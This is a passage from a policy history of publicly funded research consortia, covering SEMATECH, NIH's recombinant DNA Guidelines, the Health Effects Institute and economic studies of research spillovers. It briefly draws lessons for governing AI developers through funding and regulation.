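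Benzmiller sees this restraint as a failure. DARPA wanted research on the special-purpose chips that weapons need and on advanced ways of printing circuits. Benzmiller concludes that DARPA could not get these priorities adopted and received no tangible return on its money. The claim about returns goes too far. GAO's *SEMATECH's Technological Progress and Proposed R&D Program* (1992) reports that the National Security Agency and a naval research centre were among the first to receive new printing machines developed with SEMATECH's help. The naval centre also got an etching process that saved it considerable development time. DARPA told GAO that it was paying mainly to strengthen the industry, and that SEMATECH's members supplied about 70% of the chips in military systems. These benefits were real, but they came from work that the members wanted done anyway.

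The advisory council was supposed to give officials and outside business leaders another way to influence the plan. Almost two years after Congress created it, the council had never met, because the Secretary of Defense had not sent the President the names of its seven industry members. In 1993 Congress replaced it with a Semiconductor Technology Council, which was also only advisory and was co-chaired by a defence official and an industry executive.

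### The turn to equipment suppliers

SEMATECH originally planned to spend more than 80% of its budget in-house. It built a pilot factory in Austin to make chips with features of 0.8 micron (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre), then 0.5, then 0.35. The University of Texas provided the site and buildings. AT&T and IBM contributed chip designs and processes for the first stage, but AT&T considered its process proprietary. SEMATECH could not share the details with the other members, so they would have gained nothing if it had perfected the process.

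In early 1989 an internal study found that members expected to buy less than 40% of the equipment for their advanced factories from American suppliers. SEMATECH concluded that the suppliers might not survive the loss of business. It moved money from its work on manufacturing methods to the suppliers and dropped some subjects, including the testing and packaging of finished chips. By 1991 about 48% of the budget was going to outside research, mostly at equipment and materials companies, and SEMATECH was using only about 60% of its factory's capacity.

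GAO's *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992) blames the change of course on poor planning. It argues that if the founders had studied the suppliers properly in 1987, they could have helped the suppliers sooner and perhaps built a cheaper factory. CSIS regards the change as evidence that industry control worked. Both judgements are reasonable. The companies missed the problem at first, but they changed course within months without having to renegotiate a government contract.

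The new work was also easier for rivals to share, because a better machine helped every member that bought it and no member had to reveal its own process. The members bought so much equipment that they could also get suppliers to accept common standards. SEMATECH wrote a method for calculating the full cost of owning a machine, including the chips it spoiled. At least eight members adopted the method, and more than 100 suppliers asked for the software. This was a joint standard in the sense used here, and it spread through the members' purchasing power without a federal order.

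Some members shifted purchases toward American suppliers. Motorola had expected to use mostly foreign equipment in a new factory, but almost 80% of the equipment was to be American. Intel planned to move $150 million of purchases from foreign to American suppliers.

SEMATECH's largest research effort was in lithography, the printing of circuit patterns onto silicon. The key machine is the stepper, which projects the pattern onto one part of a wafer at a time. Japanese firms had more than 80% of the world stepper market by 1991. SEMATECH spent $145 million on lithography between 1988 and 1992, mainly with two American suppliers, GCA and Silicon Valley Group. It bought 14 GCA steppers, tested them in the factories of four members and used the results to help GCA develop a new model.

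In July 1992 GAO still counted this work among the consortium's successes. It reported that the two suppliers had closed the technology gap with Japan and that Digital Equipment would use GCA's new steppers in its next factory. GCA closed anyway. CSIS puts SEMATECH's investment in the company at $75 million and calls it perhaps the consortium's biggest failure. SEMATECH could pay for a better stepper, but its members could still buy from other suppliers. Even the test machines came only with an option to buy. IBM bought its four, while Advanced Micro Devices leased two and returned two.

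### Members and outsiders

T.J. Rodgers, president of Cypress Semiconductor, a smaller chip maker that had not joined SEMATECH, was the consortium's fiercest critic. Rodgers told Reason that in 1989 his engineers visited Westech, a maker of wafer-polishing equipment, and saw a machine that the company would not let them examine. He learned why the next year, when he read SEMATECH's contract with Westech as an expert witness in a tax dispute between SEMATECH and the local county. The contract barred Westech from selling the machine to non-members for a year.

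GAO confirms that SEMATECH's development contracts at first gave members a year's exclusive right to buy the resulting equipment. A SEMATECH spokesman defended the rule by saying that members had paid for the technology. This defence had some merit. The president of VLSI Research, a market research firm, warned that companies would have no reason to pay dues if outsiders got the same benefits. But Congress had agreed to subsidise SEMATECH partly because its results would spread, and that argument for public money grew weaker the longer members had exclusive access to the equipment.

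SEMATECH relaxed its exclusivity rule in 1991 because American suppliers needed customers around the world, including the members' Japanese competitors. Members kept the right to order and receive new equipment first, but suppliers could sell the equipment to anyone once it was ready for market. The government could have banned exclusive contracts from the start as a condition of the grant. Instead, Congress had required SEMATECH to transfer its technology quickly to its members and had made no similar provision for other American chip makers.

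Rodgers also objected that some of the dues flowed back to the members. In one project, Intel received a free $1.5 million etching machine, $700,000 towards its installation and $1.2 million to evaluate it. Rodgers calculated that the package was worth 23% of Intel's dues for the year. Intel did some work in return, since suppliers needed to know how their machines performed in a busy factory. But if members would have bought such machines anyway, they were paying less than half of the consortium's real cost.

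Small companies found it hard to join. The minimum dues of $1 million could be a larger share of their sales than big companies paid, and new members also owed dues for every year since SEMATECH's founding. GAO interviewed executives at ten chip makers outside the consortium, including Cypress. Most said their companies were too small to afford the dues, and the companies had generally benefited only slightly, if at all. Half of the executives still thought SEMATECH was improving the American industry's competitive position at least moderately.

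The magazine argued more broadly that Washington was subsidising large, established companies against younger American rivals. Six of the eight largest American chip makers had lost money the previous year, while firms that specialised in designing logic chips were growing quickly. A lawyer who represented foreign clients in trade matters wrote the article, so he was hardly neutral, but GAO's account supports his complaints about exclusive contracts and high dues.

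GAO still recommended that industry lead any future consortium of this kind. SEMATECH's members understood their weaknesses in manufacturing, and because they paid half the cost, they had a reason to care whether the research was useful. Their senior executives demanded milestones and intervened when important projects fell behind. A former under secretary of defence, interviewed for the 1989 audit, said many earlier collaborations had failed because the government defined the objectives.

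This is a good argument for letting companies choose the research, but a weaker one for letting them decide who may buy the results, because members and non-members had opposite interests in that decision. The government could have left the technical programme to the board and still protected non-members through the terms of the grant. GAO suggested a mild remedy, a cheaper associate membership that would give small companies access to parts of the programme.

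### What the auditors found in 1992

By the summer of 1992, SEMATECH was on course to show by the end of the year that it could make chips with 0.35-micron features using only American equipment. It had promised world leadership in manufacturing by then, but SEMATECH and several members told GAO that the achievement would only bring American equipment level with Japan's.

The industry as a whole was recovering. American chip makers' share of the world market rose from 34.9% in 1990 to 36.5% in 1991, according to the research firm Dataquest. The share of chips on an average American wafer that passed their final electrical test rose from 60% in 1986 to 84% in 1991, while Japan's rose from 75% to 93%. VLSI Research credited SEMATECH with narrowing the gap.

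GAO nevertheless wrote that SEMATECH's part in the recovery of market share was "not clear". One year's gain was weak evidence, and AT&T, itself a member, warned that American firms usually held their share in recessions and lost it when the market picked up. Processing a wafer now cost about the same in the United States and Japan, but mainly because the yen had risen and Japanese firms were paying more for labour, land and finance. Japan had also agreed in 1986 to minimum prices for memory chips, and Webre had noted in 1987 that American shipments were already rising, partly because Japanese firms had cut production. Reason also cited the shift in demand towards logic chips, in which American designers excelled. SEMATECH probably helped American equipment makers, since members named specific purchases they had switched to them, but the evidence that it revived the chip makers is much weaker.

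Members disagreed about whether SEMATECH was worth what they paid. Six told GAO they were at least breaking even, and AT&T and Texas Instruments said they had first done so in 1991. Three gave no overall verdict. Harris and LSI Logic were disappointed because they had wanted help with manufacturing methods more than new equipment. LSI Logic and Micron left in 1992.

It was also uncertain how much of the benefit would stay in the United States. Several members were building advanced factories in Europe and Asia, and many had formed alliances with foreign rivals. IBM, for example, was developing memory chips with Toshiba and Siemens. GAO concluded that SEMATECH could succeed technically without creating many American jobs.

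### The end of federal funding

Congress had planned to support SEMATECH for five years, until 1992, but no one had set criteria for ending the support. The consortium asked for another five years at the same rate. DARPA proposed to give it $80 million in 1993 and then make it compete with universities and individual companies for project money. This would have let DARPA choose the research it considered most important for defence. SEMATECH objected that the agency would favour work with results ten years away over technology that members could use in two or three.

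Ten of the 12 remaining members said or implied that they would not pay more to make up for a federal cut. Motorola disagreed and expected the members to find a solution. GAO listed several possible tests for ending federal support, such as whether the industry had caught up with Japan in equipment, costs and yields. SEMATECH's officials suggested a test that would have let the recipients of the subsidy decide when it should end. Support would continue until one of the largest members withdrew because it was no longer getting enough out of the consortium.

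Three congressional committees recommended another $100 million for 1993, and the grants continued. According to Benzmiller, Noyce's successor, William Spencer, asked for no more federal money in 1994, and the funding ended in 1996. The members kept SEMATECH going on their own, and DARPA no longer had a grant to withhold. The chapter on SEMATECH is still in federal law. It was last amended in 2022, to update a cross-reference, according to govinfo, the government's online publisher.

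## How safety terms entered publicly funded research, 1976–2000

Congress left safety out of the terms of SEMATECH's grant in 1987, although other public research money already carried safety terms. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, had attached them to its grants since 1976. In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the vehicle makers set up a joint institute to study the harm from exhaust fumes. In 1992 labour and community groups persuaded Congress to ask SEMATECH for safety research.

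### NIH's rules for recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA research joins genetic material from different organisms, for example by putting a virus's gene into a bacterium. In 1973 biologists began to worry that such a bacterium might escape from a laboratory and spread disease. They put off some experiments, and in 1975, at a conference at Asilomar, California, they agreed on precautions for resuming the work. NIH then asked a committee of scientists, the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, to turn the voluntary agreement into rules.

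NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, held a public hearing in February 1976 before issuing rules for the scientists NIH funded, though he could have issued them without consulting anyone. He explains in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that he wanted to calm rising tensions and prepare to defend his decisions. He released the NIH Guidelines on June 23, 1976, without waiting for the environmental impact statement that federal law could require, which might have taken years. By then, scientists were becoming less willing to abide by the Asilomar agreement, and opponents in several towns were threatening to get the research regulated or banned locally.

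The Guidelines assigned each type of experiment levels of physical and biological containment. A biologist working with a more worrying gene needed a more secure laboratory and a bacterial strain less able to survive outside it. The Guidelines prohibited some experiments altogether, including deliberately releasing altered organisms into the environment.

NIH had no power to fine or prosecute a scientist who ignored the Guidelines, but it could withhold grants. The first version applied only to research that NIH supported (Congressional Research Service, 1982), whether in its own laboratories or by its grantees and contractors (NIH, 1976).

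A later revision of the NIH Guidelines covered all recombinant DNA research at any institution that received NIH money for such work. If a university has an NIH grant for one recombinant DNA project and a drug company pays for another, both projects must follow the Guidelines. The university can lose its NIH money over a breach in the company-funded project, so it has a reason to police research that NIH does not fund.

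Each institution had to set up a biosafety committee to review its recombinant DNA research, and this committee did much of the enforcement. It needed at least five members, two of them from outside the institution. The NIH Guidelines in the Federal Register (1994) also set out duties for the institution itself, a biological safety officer and the scientist leading the project. The riskiest experiments needed approval from NIH as well as the local committee. In 2002 NIH still required institutions to register their committees and report the members' names every year.

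The first Guidelines were hard to change. Fredrickson writes that within six months they clearly needed revision, but NIH had included no procedure for it, and the new version took effect only in January 1979. The molecular biologists who wrote the rules had brought in too few experts on infection, who knew that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was unlikely to cause an epidemic. Scientists also had to get NIH's approval before changing an ongoing project. They were partly to blame for the resulting delays, since they had wanted NIH to make these decisions so that local committees would not second-guess their experiments.

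Opponents used the courts and the procedure for revising the rules to slow the research. Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, sued to stop all recombinant DNA research. Another plaintiff sued to block an experiment meant to measure the risks and lost in March 1978. The 1979 version of the rules exempted many experiments that scientists now considered harmless, relaxed containment for others and gave institutions more discretion. It also added more members of the public to the advisory committee and allowed the rules to be abolished once they were no longer needed.

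### How the Guidelines reached private firms

In 1976, NIH supported most, but not all, recombinant DNA research. Senators Edward Kennedy and Jacob Javits asked President Ford in July to extend the NIH Guidelines to all federal and private research. That autumn the other federal research agencies readily agreed to apply the Guidelines to the work they funded or conducted. Private companies were harder to bring under the Guidelines because few depended on federal grants. A committee of the agencies concluded that only a new law could cover all the research in the country.

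In 1977 and 1978, members of Congress introduced 12 bills to regulate the research. Some would have let states and cities set stricter rules, while others would have overridden local rules. The early bills also contained heavy penalties. Scientists and their professional societies lobbied against the bills, Congress lost interest, and none became law.

Companies that followed the Guidelines did so partly by choice. The 1994 version has separate sections on compliance and voluntary compliance. A firm that volunteered could show its neighbours and investors that it met the same standard as a university. But it had to submit details of its research to a public agency, and Fredrickson admitted in his account that NIH had limited power to keep such data secret.

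When Joseph Califano, the cabinet secretary responsible for NIH, released the 1979 version, he also took steps to have the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), EPA and other regulators use their existing powers to extend the Guidelines to private research. Even a drug maker that did without NIH's money needed FDA approval to sell a drug. Fredrickson considered these steps a helpful alternative to legislation. They still did not cover companies that took no federal money and had no product before a regulator.

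The NIH Guidelines were a conduct condition, and NIH's leverage came from its funding. Califano added regulation to reach firms that grants could not. NIH chose the projects and its grantees had no joint plan, so the arrangement was not a research consortium. It shows, however, that a funder can control how scientists work, and scientists' complaints about delay are good evidence that they took the rules seriously. It is much less clear whether the Guidelines prevented any harm. Fredrickson called the hazards "conjectural" and thought that people might one day regard the whole affair as a social aberration.

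### The Health Effects Institute

Exhaust fumes were plainly harmful, but EPA and the vehicle makers fought over how harmful they were and how strict the limits should be. EPA could be accused of exaggerating the danger and the companies of playing it down. In 1980 the two sides chartered the Health Effects Institute, a non-profit in Boston, to do research that both would trust, according to EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019).

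The Health Effects Institute gets half of its core funds from EPA and half from the motor vehicle industry (Heierbacher, *Health Effects Institute (United States)*, 2010). GAO's 1986 audit, *Air Quality Standards*, counted 24 vehicle and engine manufacturers among the funders. At that time the institute had completed four projects and had 49 under way at an estimated cost of $15 million. EPA later awarded it a $25 million grant for 2015–2020.

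An equal split of the funding would not by itself stop the funders from steering the research, so the institute's structure is meant to prevent that. Its board is independent of the sponsors. One committee of outside scientists chooses and oversees the studies, and a second committee, which had no part in choosing them, reviews the results. The institute publishes the second committee's comments alongside the study. According to the Health Effects Institute's *About HEI*, government, industry, environmental groups and others can suggest priorities, but independent experts select the research.

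The institute also refuses to recommend policies. In a presentation to the National Academies, the Health Effects Institute explained that its board worries people might suspect its later findings were meant to support any position it took. This refusal makes the institute more useful to both funders, but the institute cannot itself turn evidence of harm into a limit on emissions.

Its best-known work was a reanalysis of two studies by other researchers. The Harvard Six Cities Study, published in 1993, followed more than 8,000 adults and found that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted one, after allowing for smoking and other differences. The other, larger study used American Cancer Society data on about half a million people. Both linked deaths to fine particles, which are small enough to travel deep into the lungs. EPA relied heavily on the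 two studies when it set its first limits on fine particles in 1997.

Industry groups and some members of Congress objected that outsiders could not check the results. The Harvard researchers had promised their subjects confidentiality and did not want to publish the raw data. EPA, industry and Congress called for a reanalysis, and the institute arranged for an independent team to do it with access to all the data. The team first compared the data with the original records and repeated the original calculations. It then tried other statistical methods and tested whether differences in income, climate, health care and other pollutants could explain the deaths.

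The team's results, published in 2000, closely matched the original estimates. The link between fine particles and deaths held in most of the further tests, though it was stronger among people with less education. The reanalysis came too late to influence the 1997 limits, but it answered the charge that EPA had relied on secret and possibly faulty data, and EPA used it in its next review of the limits. Industry had asked for the reanalysis and paid half of the institute's core budget, so it found the result hard to dismiss.

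The Health Effects Institute's *Energy Research Program* (2025) claims more broadly that the institute's research has played a "prominent and critical role" in American air quality standards. The institute is describing its own importance, but the reanalysis is a good example in favour of the claim.

Of the four kinds of safety term, the institute's funding most closely matches the safety set-aside, although its whole budget goes to studying harm. The government's leverage came from regulation as well as money. EPA was going to limit emissions whether or not the vehicle makers paid for research, so the makers had a strong interest in the quality of the evidence. They paid half the budget and in return got research that EPA did not control. The institute imposed no conduct condition on them, and the data that the reanalysis team inspected belonged to academic researchers, not to companies.

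### The campaign for a cleaner chip

Chip factories of the 1980s used solvents, acids and poisonous gases, and some of the chemicals leaked into drinking water. *From Clean Rooms to Dirty Water*, a history of the dispute in Silicon Valley, credits labour activists with starting the local movement against toxic chemicals. They hoped to unionise the chip plants, so they attacked the companies' safety record. They also pushed for the clean-up of polluted groundwater, but they failed to organise the workers.

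By the early 1990s activists wanted the industry to stop using the chemicals, and SEMATECH gave them one target instead of a dozen companies. The consortium depended on federal funding, and Congress had to decide in 1992 whether to renew it. The Campaign for Responsible Technology, a coalition of community, labour and environmental groups, asked Congress to make the environment an explicit goal of SEMATECH and an item in its budget. The Christian Science Monitor's *Getting Silicon Valley Behind a Green Chip* reported that the activists had little political influence. But the Pentagon wanted to phase out SEMATECH's dedicated funding and LSI Logic was leaving, so the consortium might need even their support.

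SEMATECH's response to the campaign was inconsistent. In August 1991 the activists asked which dangerous substances it used and how it planned to eliminate them, and got no answer. In September, after a local organiser criticised it in the press, SEMATECH wrote that it would not continue the dialogue. In November the campaign published its letters to two members of Congress. On the same day SEMATECH wrote that it was still open to talks, but it still did not provide a list of the substances.

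SEMATECH's spokesman said the consortium was already doing a great deal of environmental work. It had shown how to purify and reuse acid, for example, and had replaced arsine, a highly poisonous gas, with solid arsenic in some uses. Rand Wilson, the campaign's coordinator, called the switch to solid arsenic an important achievement but wanted SEMATECH to aim for a chip made without toxic chemicals.

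The campaign allied with a network of community groups in the Southwest, where many of the new chip factories were. *High-Risk High-Tech* (Paterson, 1993) reports that organisers lobbied Ron Dellums, a Democratic congressman from California, and that Congress authorised $10 million in SEMATECH's 1993 budget for research on environmentally benign chips. That was about a tenth of the federal grant and a twentieth of the consortium's total budget.

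The groups had asked the industry and its regulators for much more. Their demands in October 1992 included better safety training, jobs for local residents, limits on executive pay, an end to the use of temporary employment agencies and respect for workers' right to organise. Research money was the easiest demand for SEMATECH to meet, because it did not require members to change how they treated their workers.

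### How binding the request was

Paterson writes that the legislation required SEMATECH to consult environmental and labour groups about how to spend the money. SEMATECH (1997) describes a weaker obligation in its final report to the Defense Department. It says the House Armed Services Committee recommended specific sums for environmental work in 1993, 1994 and 1995, but that these recommendations, made in the conference reports that accompany the final version of a bill, did not have the force of law.

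The section headings in the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 1993* (1992) support SEMATECH's account. The part on research has no section on SEMATECH, but it has one that reserves $200 million for a separate environmental research programme. Congress set a stricter condition for the V-22 Osprey aircraft. After a prototype crashed in July 1992, the act barred the Navy from committing more than half of that year's money for the aircraft until the Marine Corps had reported on the causes. SEMATECH faced no comparable threat that its funding would be halted if it neglected its environmental research.

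SEMATECH complied anyway and sent DARPA an account of its environmental, safety and health spending each year. It says it spent more than the recommended sums in all three years, sometimes more than twice as much. It evidently found the recommendation hard to ignore because the committee that made it would consider SEMATECH's funding again the following year.

The spending figures are weak evidence of the campaign's effect. Congress set a minimum without first establishing how much SEMATECH was already spending on such work, and the consortium had claimed before the vote to be doing a great deal of it. If it was already spending $10 million a year, it could meet the target by relabelling existing projects. The campaign probably had some effect on SEMATECH's priorities, but no published baseline shows how much of the money was new.

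### What the money paid for

In fiscal year 1994, SEMATECH invested more than $20 million in 46 environmental, safety or health projects, according to the Research Triangle Institute's *Workshop on Pollution Prevention Research Needs for the Semiconductor and Electronic Industries* (1995). EPA spent about $1 million on its own electronics research at the time. SEMATECH also funded about $11 million of university research on topics such as saving water and destroying or replacing perfluorocarbons, a group of greenhouse gases.

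Some projects dealt directly with danger to workers. One compared how factories handled silane, a gas that can catch fire on contact with air, and looked for substitutes. Others had both environmental and ordinary manufacturing benefits. SEMATECH worked on moisture sensors that would prevent corrosion in chips and reduce water and chemical use. An accountant could reasonably count such a project as environmental research, although the members would have wanted the sensors anyway.

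The consortium also led the writing of a 15-year plan for environmental, safety and health research across the industry. The plan covered worker protection, machine design, and the use of chemicals, energy and water. SEMATECH let environmental and labour organisations review the draft, along with companies and congressional staff, though reviewers have less influence than people who help choose the projects. The industry's general technology plan of 1994 included environment, safety and health among its eight critical areas, but SEMATECH could not afford to pursue everything on the list.

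In 1996, the year SEMATECH's federal funding ended, another federal agency began to pay for similar research. The National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Semiconductor Research Corporation, which funds university research for the chip industry, set up a centre for environmentally benign chip manufacturing. Each promised $1 million a year for five years, and SEMATECH added $750,000 to get it started, according to NSF's *$10 Million Research Center Aims to Advance Environmentally Benign Semiconductor Manufacturing* (1996). The University of Arizona led the centre, with MIT, Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley, as partners.

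The centre's researchers looked for safer solvents and for ways to use less energy and less of the highly purified water that factories need to rinse silicon wafers. Companies helped plan the research and took students as interns, so that future engineers would learn to consider safety while designing a process instead of adding it afterwards. Three more institutions joined in 1998, according to NSF. By then the research had a funder that did not depend on SEMATECH's relations with Congress.

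### Safety guidelines and evidence from factories

SEMATECH helped write uniform environmental, safety and health guidelines for makers of chip manufacturing equipment, and worked with the industry to get them adopted. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *SEMATECH semiconductor manufacturing equipment development*, it standardised them with SEMI, the equipment suppliers' association. A machine built to common guidelines can protect workers in every factory that uses it, including those whose owners never joined SEMATECH.

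The guidelines were a joint standard, backed by the members' purchasing power. Work on them had probably begun before the $10 million arrived, so they can't be credited entirely to that money. By January 1993, three months after the defence act became law, SEMATECH's spokesman was already citing its research on equipment safety guidelines as an example of its leadership.

SEMATECH provided limited evidence of change. It reported reusing more than 90% of its sulphuric acid, which reduced the amount it had to transport and neutralise. That figure covers SEMATECH's own operations, and the final report gives no numbers for injuries, chemical exposure or pollution at its members' factories.

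The industry made at least one large change. By 1996 most chip makers had voluntarily stopped using certain glycol ethers, a family of solvents, according to NSF. But companies had strong reasons to do this even without SEMATECH. A Johns Hopkins University study of IBM chip workers had found a high rate of miscarriages, as had a 1986 study at a Digital Equipment factory, and the industry's trade association was paying for its own health study. EPA also ran a voluntary programme to halve releases of 17 toxic chemicals by 1995, and many electronics companies took part.

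SEMATECH still had an environment, safety and health division in 2002, six years after its federal grant ended. Worth, who worked there on reducing the industry's use of resources, argued that using fewer resources also lowers operating costs, which helps to explain why companies kept paying for the work. Members had less reason to continue work that protected people but saved no money.

Congress had used SEMATECH's need for another year's grant to obtain a non-binding safety set-aside. The hazard came from making chips, regardless of how customers later used them. A comparable term for AI developers might address pollution from data centres, but it would not address what their models can do.

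### Hazards, measurement and regulators in AI

The miscarriage studies gave campaigners a specific injury and a list of suspected chemicals, and EPA could name the exhaust gases it wanted to study. Some dangers of advanced AI, such as fraud, are familiar, but the worst that researchers fear have not happened, and experts disagree about how likely they are. NIH faced this kind of uncertainty in 1976, and its advisory committee, which ranked the hazards by vote, got some of the rankings wrong. AI developers and officials will probably make similar mistakes, so any conduct condition for them would need a revision procedure, which NIH left out at first.

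Harm from air pollution is also easier to measure than harm from AI. The reanalysis team could compare particles in the air with death records collected over many years, without relying on a company's word. A frontier developer may replace a model within months, and outsiders usually cannot study it closely unless the developer cooperates. The Health Effects Institute managed without an access term because it could measure vehicle exhaust, but an AI institute modelled on it would need one as well as money.

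EPA and FDA already had legal powers over the industries concerned. Evidence from the Health Effects Institute could lead to a new pollution limit, and FDA could press drug makers to follow rules that NIH had written for universities. When the United States began forming AI safety partnerships in 2023, no federal agency had to approve a frontier model before its release. Evidence of danger might persuade a developer to act, but there was no established regulator to insist on it.

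NIH also had financial leverage because it paid for most of the country's recombinant DNA research, and a university that rejected the Guidelines would have had trouble replacing the money. Governments lack this leverage over the largest AI companies, which can turn to investors instead. To impose a similar condition on one of them, a government would have to offer something the company could not easily buy, or act through a regulator as Califano did.

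## What economists found about research consortia, 1988–2003

When federal funding for SEMATECH ended, there was still no agreement on whether the consortium had led its members to do more research. By then economists had a theory of when cooperation should increase research. They published the first statistical studies of SEMATECH in 1996, and studies of Japan's consortia soon followed. Much of this research concerns spillovers between rival firms.

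### A model of two rivals

d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, analysed two firms that make the same product. The firms first choose how much research to do, and then compete by choosing how much to produce. As real examples of companies that share research and remain rivals in the market, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin give ESPRIT, MCC and Japan's VLSI project.

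In a simple version of the model, the price is a − Q, where Q is the two firms' total output, so the price falls as they sell more. Making one unit costs firm i

c − xᵢ − βxⱼ

Here xᵢ is the amount by which the firm's own research cuts its unit cost, xⱼ is the same amount for its rival, and β is the spillover. If β is 0.8, research that saves one firm $1 a unit also saves its rival 80 cents. Research costs each firm γx²/2, so each additional dollar saved per unit costs more than the last.

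The solution starts with the second stage. Each firm chooses the output that earns it the most, given what the other produces, and firm i ends up making

qᵢ = [(a − c) + (2 − β)xᵢ + (2β − 1)xⱼ] / 3

units. Its profit is qᵢ² minus the cost of its research.

In the first stage, a firm acting alone adds research until another small step would cost more than it earns. An extra unit of research earns the firm about (2/3)(2 − β)qᵢ and costs it γxᵢ. Setting these equal for two identical firms gives

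x alone = (a − c)(2 − β) / [4.5γ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]

Firms that set their research together, but still compete on sales, also count what their research does to each other's profit. This adds the factor 2β − 1 from the output formula to the factor 2 − β. The sum is 1 + β, and the result becomes

x together = (a − c)(1 + β) / [4.5γ − (1 + β)²]

The two formulas give the same answer when β is 0.5. If one firm's research cuts its own unit cost by $1, its rival saves β dollars a unit but faces a stronger competitor. In this model, a fall in a firm's own cost helps it twice as much as an equal fall in its competitor's cost hurts it. A saving of 50 cents therefore exactly makes up for the competitor's saving of $1.

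When spillovers are above 0.5, a firm's research helps its rival on balance. A firm acting alone ignores that benefit and does too little research, so cooperation increases it. When spillovers are below 0.5, research hurts the rival, and firms that decide together do less of it to avoid harming each other. The 0.5 threshold depends on the assumption that the firms sell identical products. If their products differed, each firm would lose less from the other's success, and cooperation would increase research at lower spillovers too.

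### A worked example

Let a be 20, c be 10 and γ be 2. The formulas then give these results:

| Spillover (β) | How firms set research | Research per firm (x) | Unit cost | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Alone | 1.75 | 6.84 | 11.23 | 16.16 |
| 0.8 | Together | 3.13 | 4.38 | 9.58 | 17.36 |
| 0.2 | Alone | 2.63 | 6.84 | 11.23 | 12.31 |
| 0.2 | Together | 1.59 | 8.10 | 12.06 | 13.23 |

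(The costs and prices for firms acting alone match only because 0.2 and 0.8 are equally far from 0.5.)

Cooperation raises research by more than three-quarters and customers pay less with the large spillover, but it cuts research by about 40% and customers pay more with the small one. The firms earn more from cooperating in both cases, so a government can't tell from their eagerness to form a consortium whether they will do more research or less.

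If the firms also agreed on how much to sell, then at a spillover of 0.8 they would do even more research, 3.78 each, but they would restrict output and charge 11.60, more than they would without any cooperation. This supports Congress's 1984 decision to protect joint research but not joint marketing. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin note that their results agree with American and European antitrust rules that permit cooperative research. They also find that firms do less research than would be best for society, whether they cooperate or not.

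In a 1990 erratum to *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin corrected a reversed inequality. When spillovers are small, firms that compete in both research and sales do the most research, rather than firms that cooperate in both. They also discussed what determines the spillover rate, β. Generic, precompetitive research tends to leak more than the development of a particular product, and members of a consortium learn more from one another than outsiders do. In a fully integrated joint laboratory, β could reach 1.

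A consortium can therefore change the spillover as well as respond to it. In the example, suppose two firms start with a spillover of 0.2 and do 2.63 units of research each. They then agree to share all their results, which raises the spillover to 1. If they also decide together how much research to do, each does 4.00 units. If each still decides alone, each does 1.43 units, because it can use the research the other pays for. A consortium that shares results needs some way to make members pay, such as SEMATECH's compulsory dues.

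The paper acknowledges that its model leaves out a great deal, including outsiders, subsidies and uncertainty about whether research will succeed. The model gives a reason to expect that some consortia raise research and others reduce it, but only data can show which SEMATECH did.

### SEMATECH and its members' research budgets

Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, compared two explanations of what SEMATECH did for its members. One, the "commitment" hypothesis, was that the consortium committed firms to research that each would rather have left to the others. If so, members' total research spending should have risen, but by no more than their dues, which were normally 1% of chip sales and totaled about $100 million a year.

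Under the "sharing" hypothesis, SEMATECH did research once that each member would otherwise have done separately. Members' research spending should therefore fall, which would be desirable because they would learn just as much for less money.

The hypotheses also have different implications for a government's leverage. If a consortium exists to pay for research that leaks to everyone, each firm is tempted to stay out, and Irwin and Klenow consider the subsidy crucial to keeping the members together. If it exists to avoid duplicated research, firms have a good private reason to join, and Irwin and Klenow consider a subsidy unnecessary. A threat to withdraw federal money should therefore give the government much more leverage over a consortium whose research leaks to everyone.

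Irwin and Klenow used the published accounts from 1970 to 1993 of 71 American firms whose main business was semiconductors. Only six of SEMATECH's 14 founding members met that description: Advanced Micro Devices, Intel, LSI Logic, Micron, National Semiconductor and Texas Instruments. The sample left out diversified companies such as IBM and AT&T.

Members' average research spending rose from 10.5% of sales before 1988 to 11.4% afterwards, while the average for non-members rose from 7.4% to 11.3%. Part of the non-members' rise could have come from new companies that did more research than the ones they replaced. Irwin and Klenow therefore used a regression to estimate how membership changed the share of sales a firm spent on research, controlling for the firm's usual share, its share the year before, its age and industry-wide conditions that year.

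Most of their estimates put the reduction in members' research spending between 1.0% and 1.8% of sales. In 1991 the members in the sample had sales of $20.7 billion and spent $2.2 billion on research, or 10.6% of sales. At a typical reduction of 1.4% of sales, they would have spent 12%, or about $2.5 billion, without SEMATECH. The study's main result is this cut of about $300 million a year. It is more than SEMATECH's whole annual budget of about $200 million, which is possible if one shared project replaced several private ones.

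The authors took this as support for the sharing hypothesis over the commitment hypothesis. Their other findings were less precise. Members' profits as a share of sales rose by about five to seven percentage points relative to those of other firms, but by less as a share of assets. They found no clear effect on investment, and productivity varied too much from year to year for them to detect an effect. They also asked all 14 past and present members whether SEMATECH had changed their total research spending. Of the five that replied, three reported no effect and two said that more efficient research had let them spend less.

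The method could compare members only with non-members. If the threat from SEMATECH led non-members to spend more on research, their increase would look like a cut by members in the regression. Firms also chose whether to join, and those that did may have been planning to change their spending anyway. Irwin and Klenow controlled for lasting differences between firms, which deals with only part of this problem.

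### The reanalysis of 2003

Flamm and Wang obtained some of Irwin and Klenow's original data for *SEMATECH Revisited* (2003) but could not reproduce many of the published results. Irwin and Klenow had swapped the labels on their regressions for research as a share of sales and research as a share of assets. They had also reported one estimate, which weighted all firms equally, as a cut of 1.04 percentage points when it should have been about 0.01. A version that gave larger firms more weight still showed a cut of 1.53 points, so the result depended heavily on the biggest companies.

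The comparison group was another weakness. Twelve of the 71 firms were not directly involved in making semiconductors, ten designed chips without manufacturing them, and 11 made only simple devices such as single transistors. All six SEMATECH members belonged to a group of 11 large chip makers with broad product ranges, which left five non-members that closely resembled them. When Flamm and Wang looked at this group alone, they could not distinguish the effect of membership from zero. When they added chip makers with narrower ranges and gave large firms more weight, they again found a cut of about 1.5 points.

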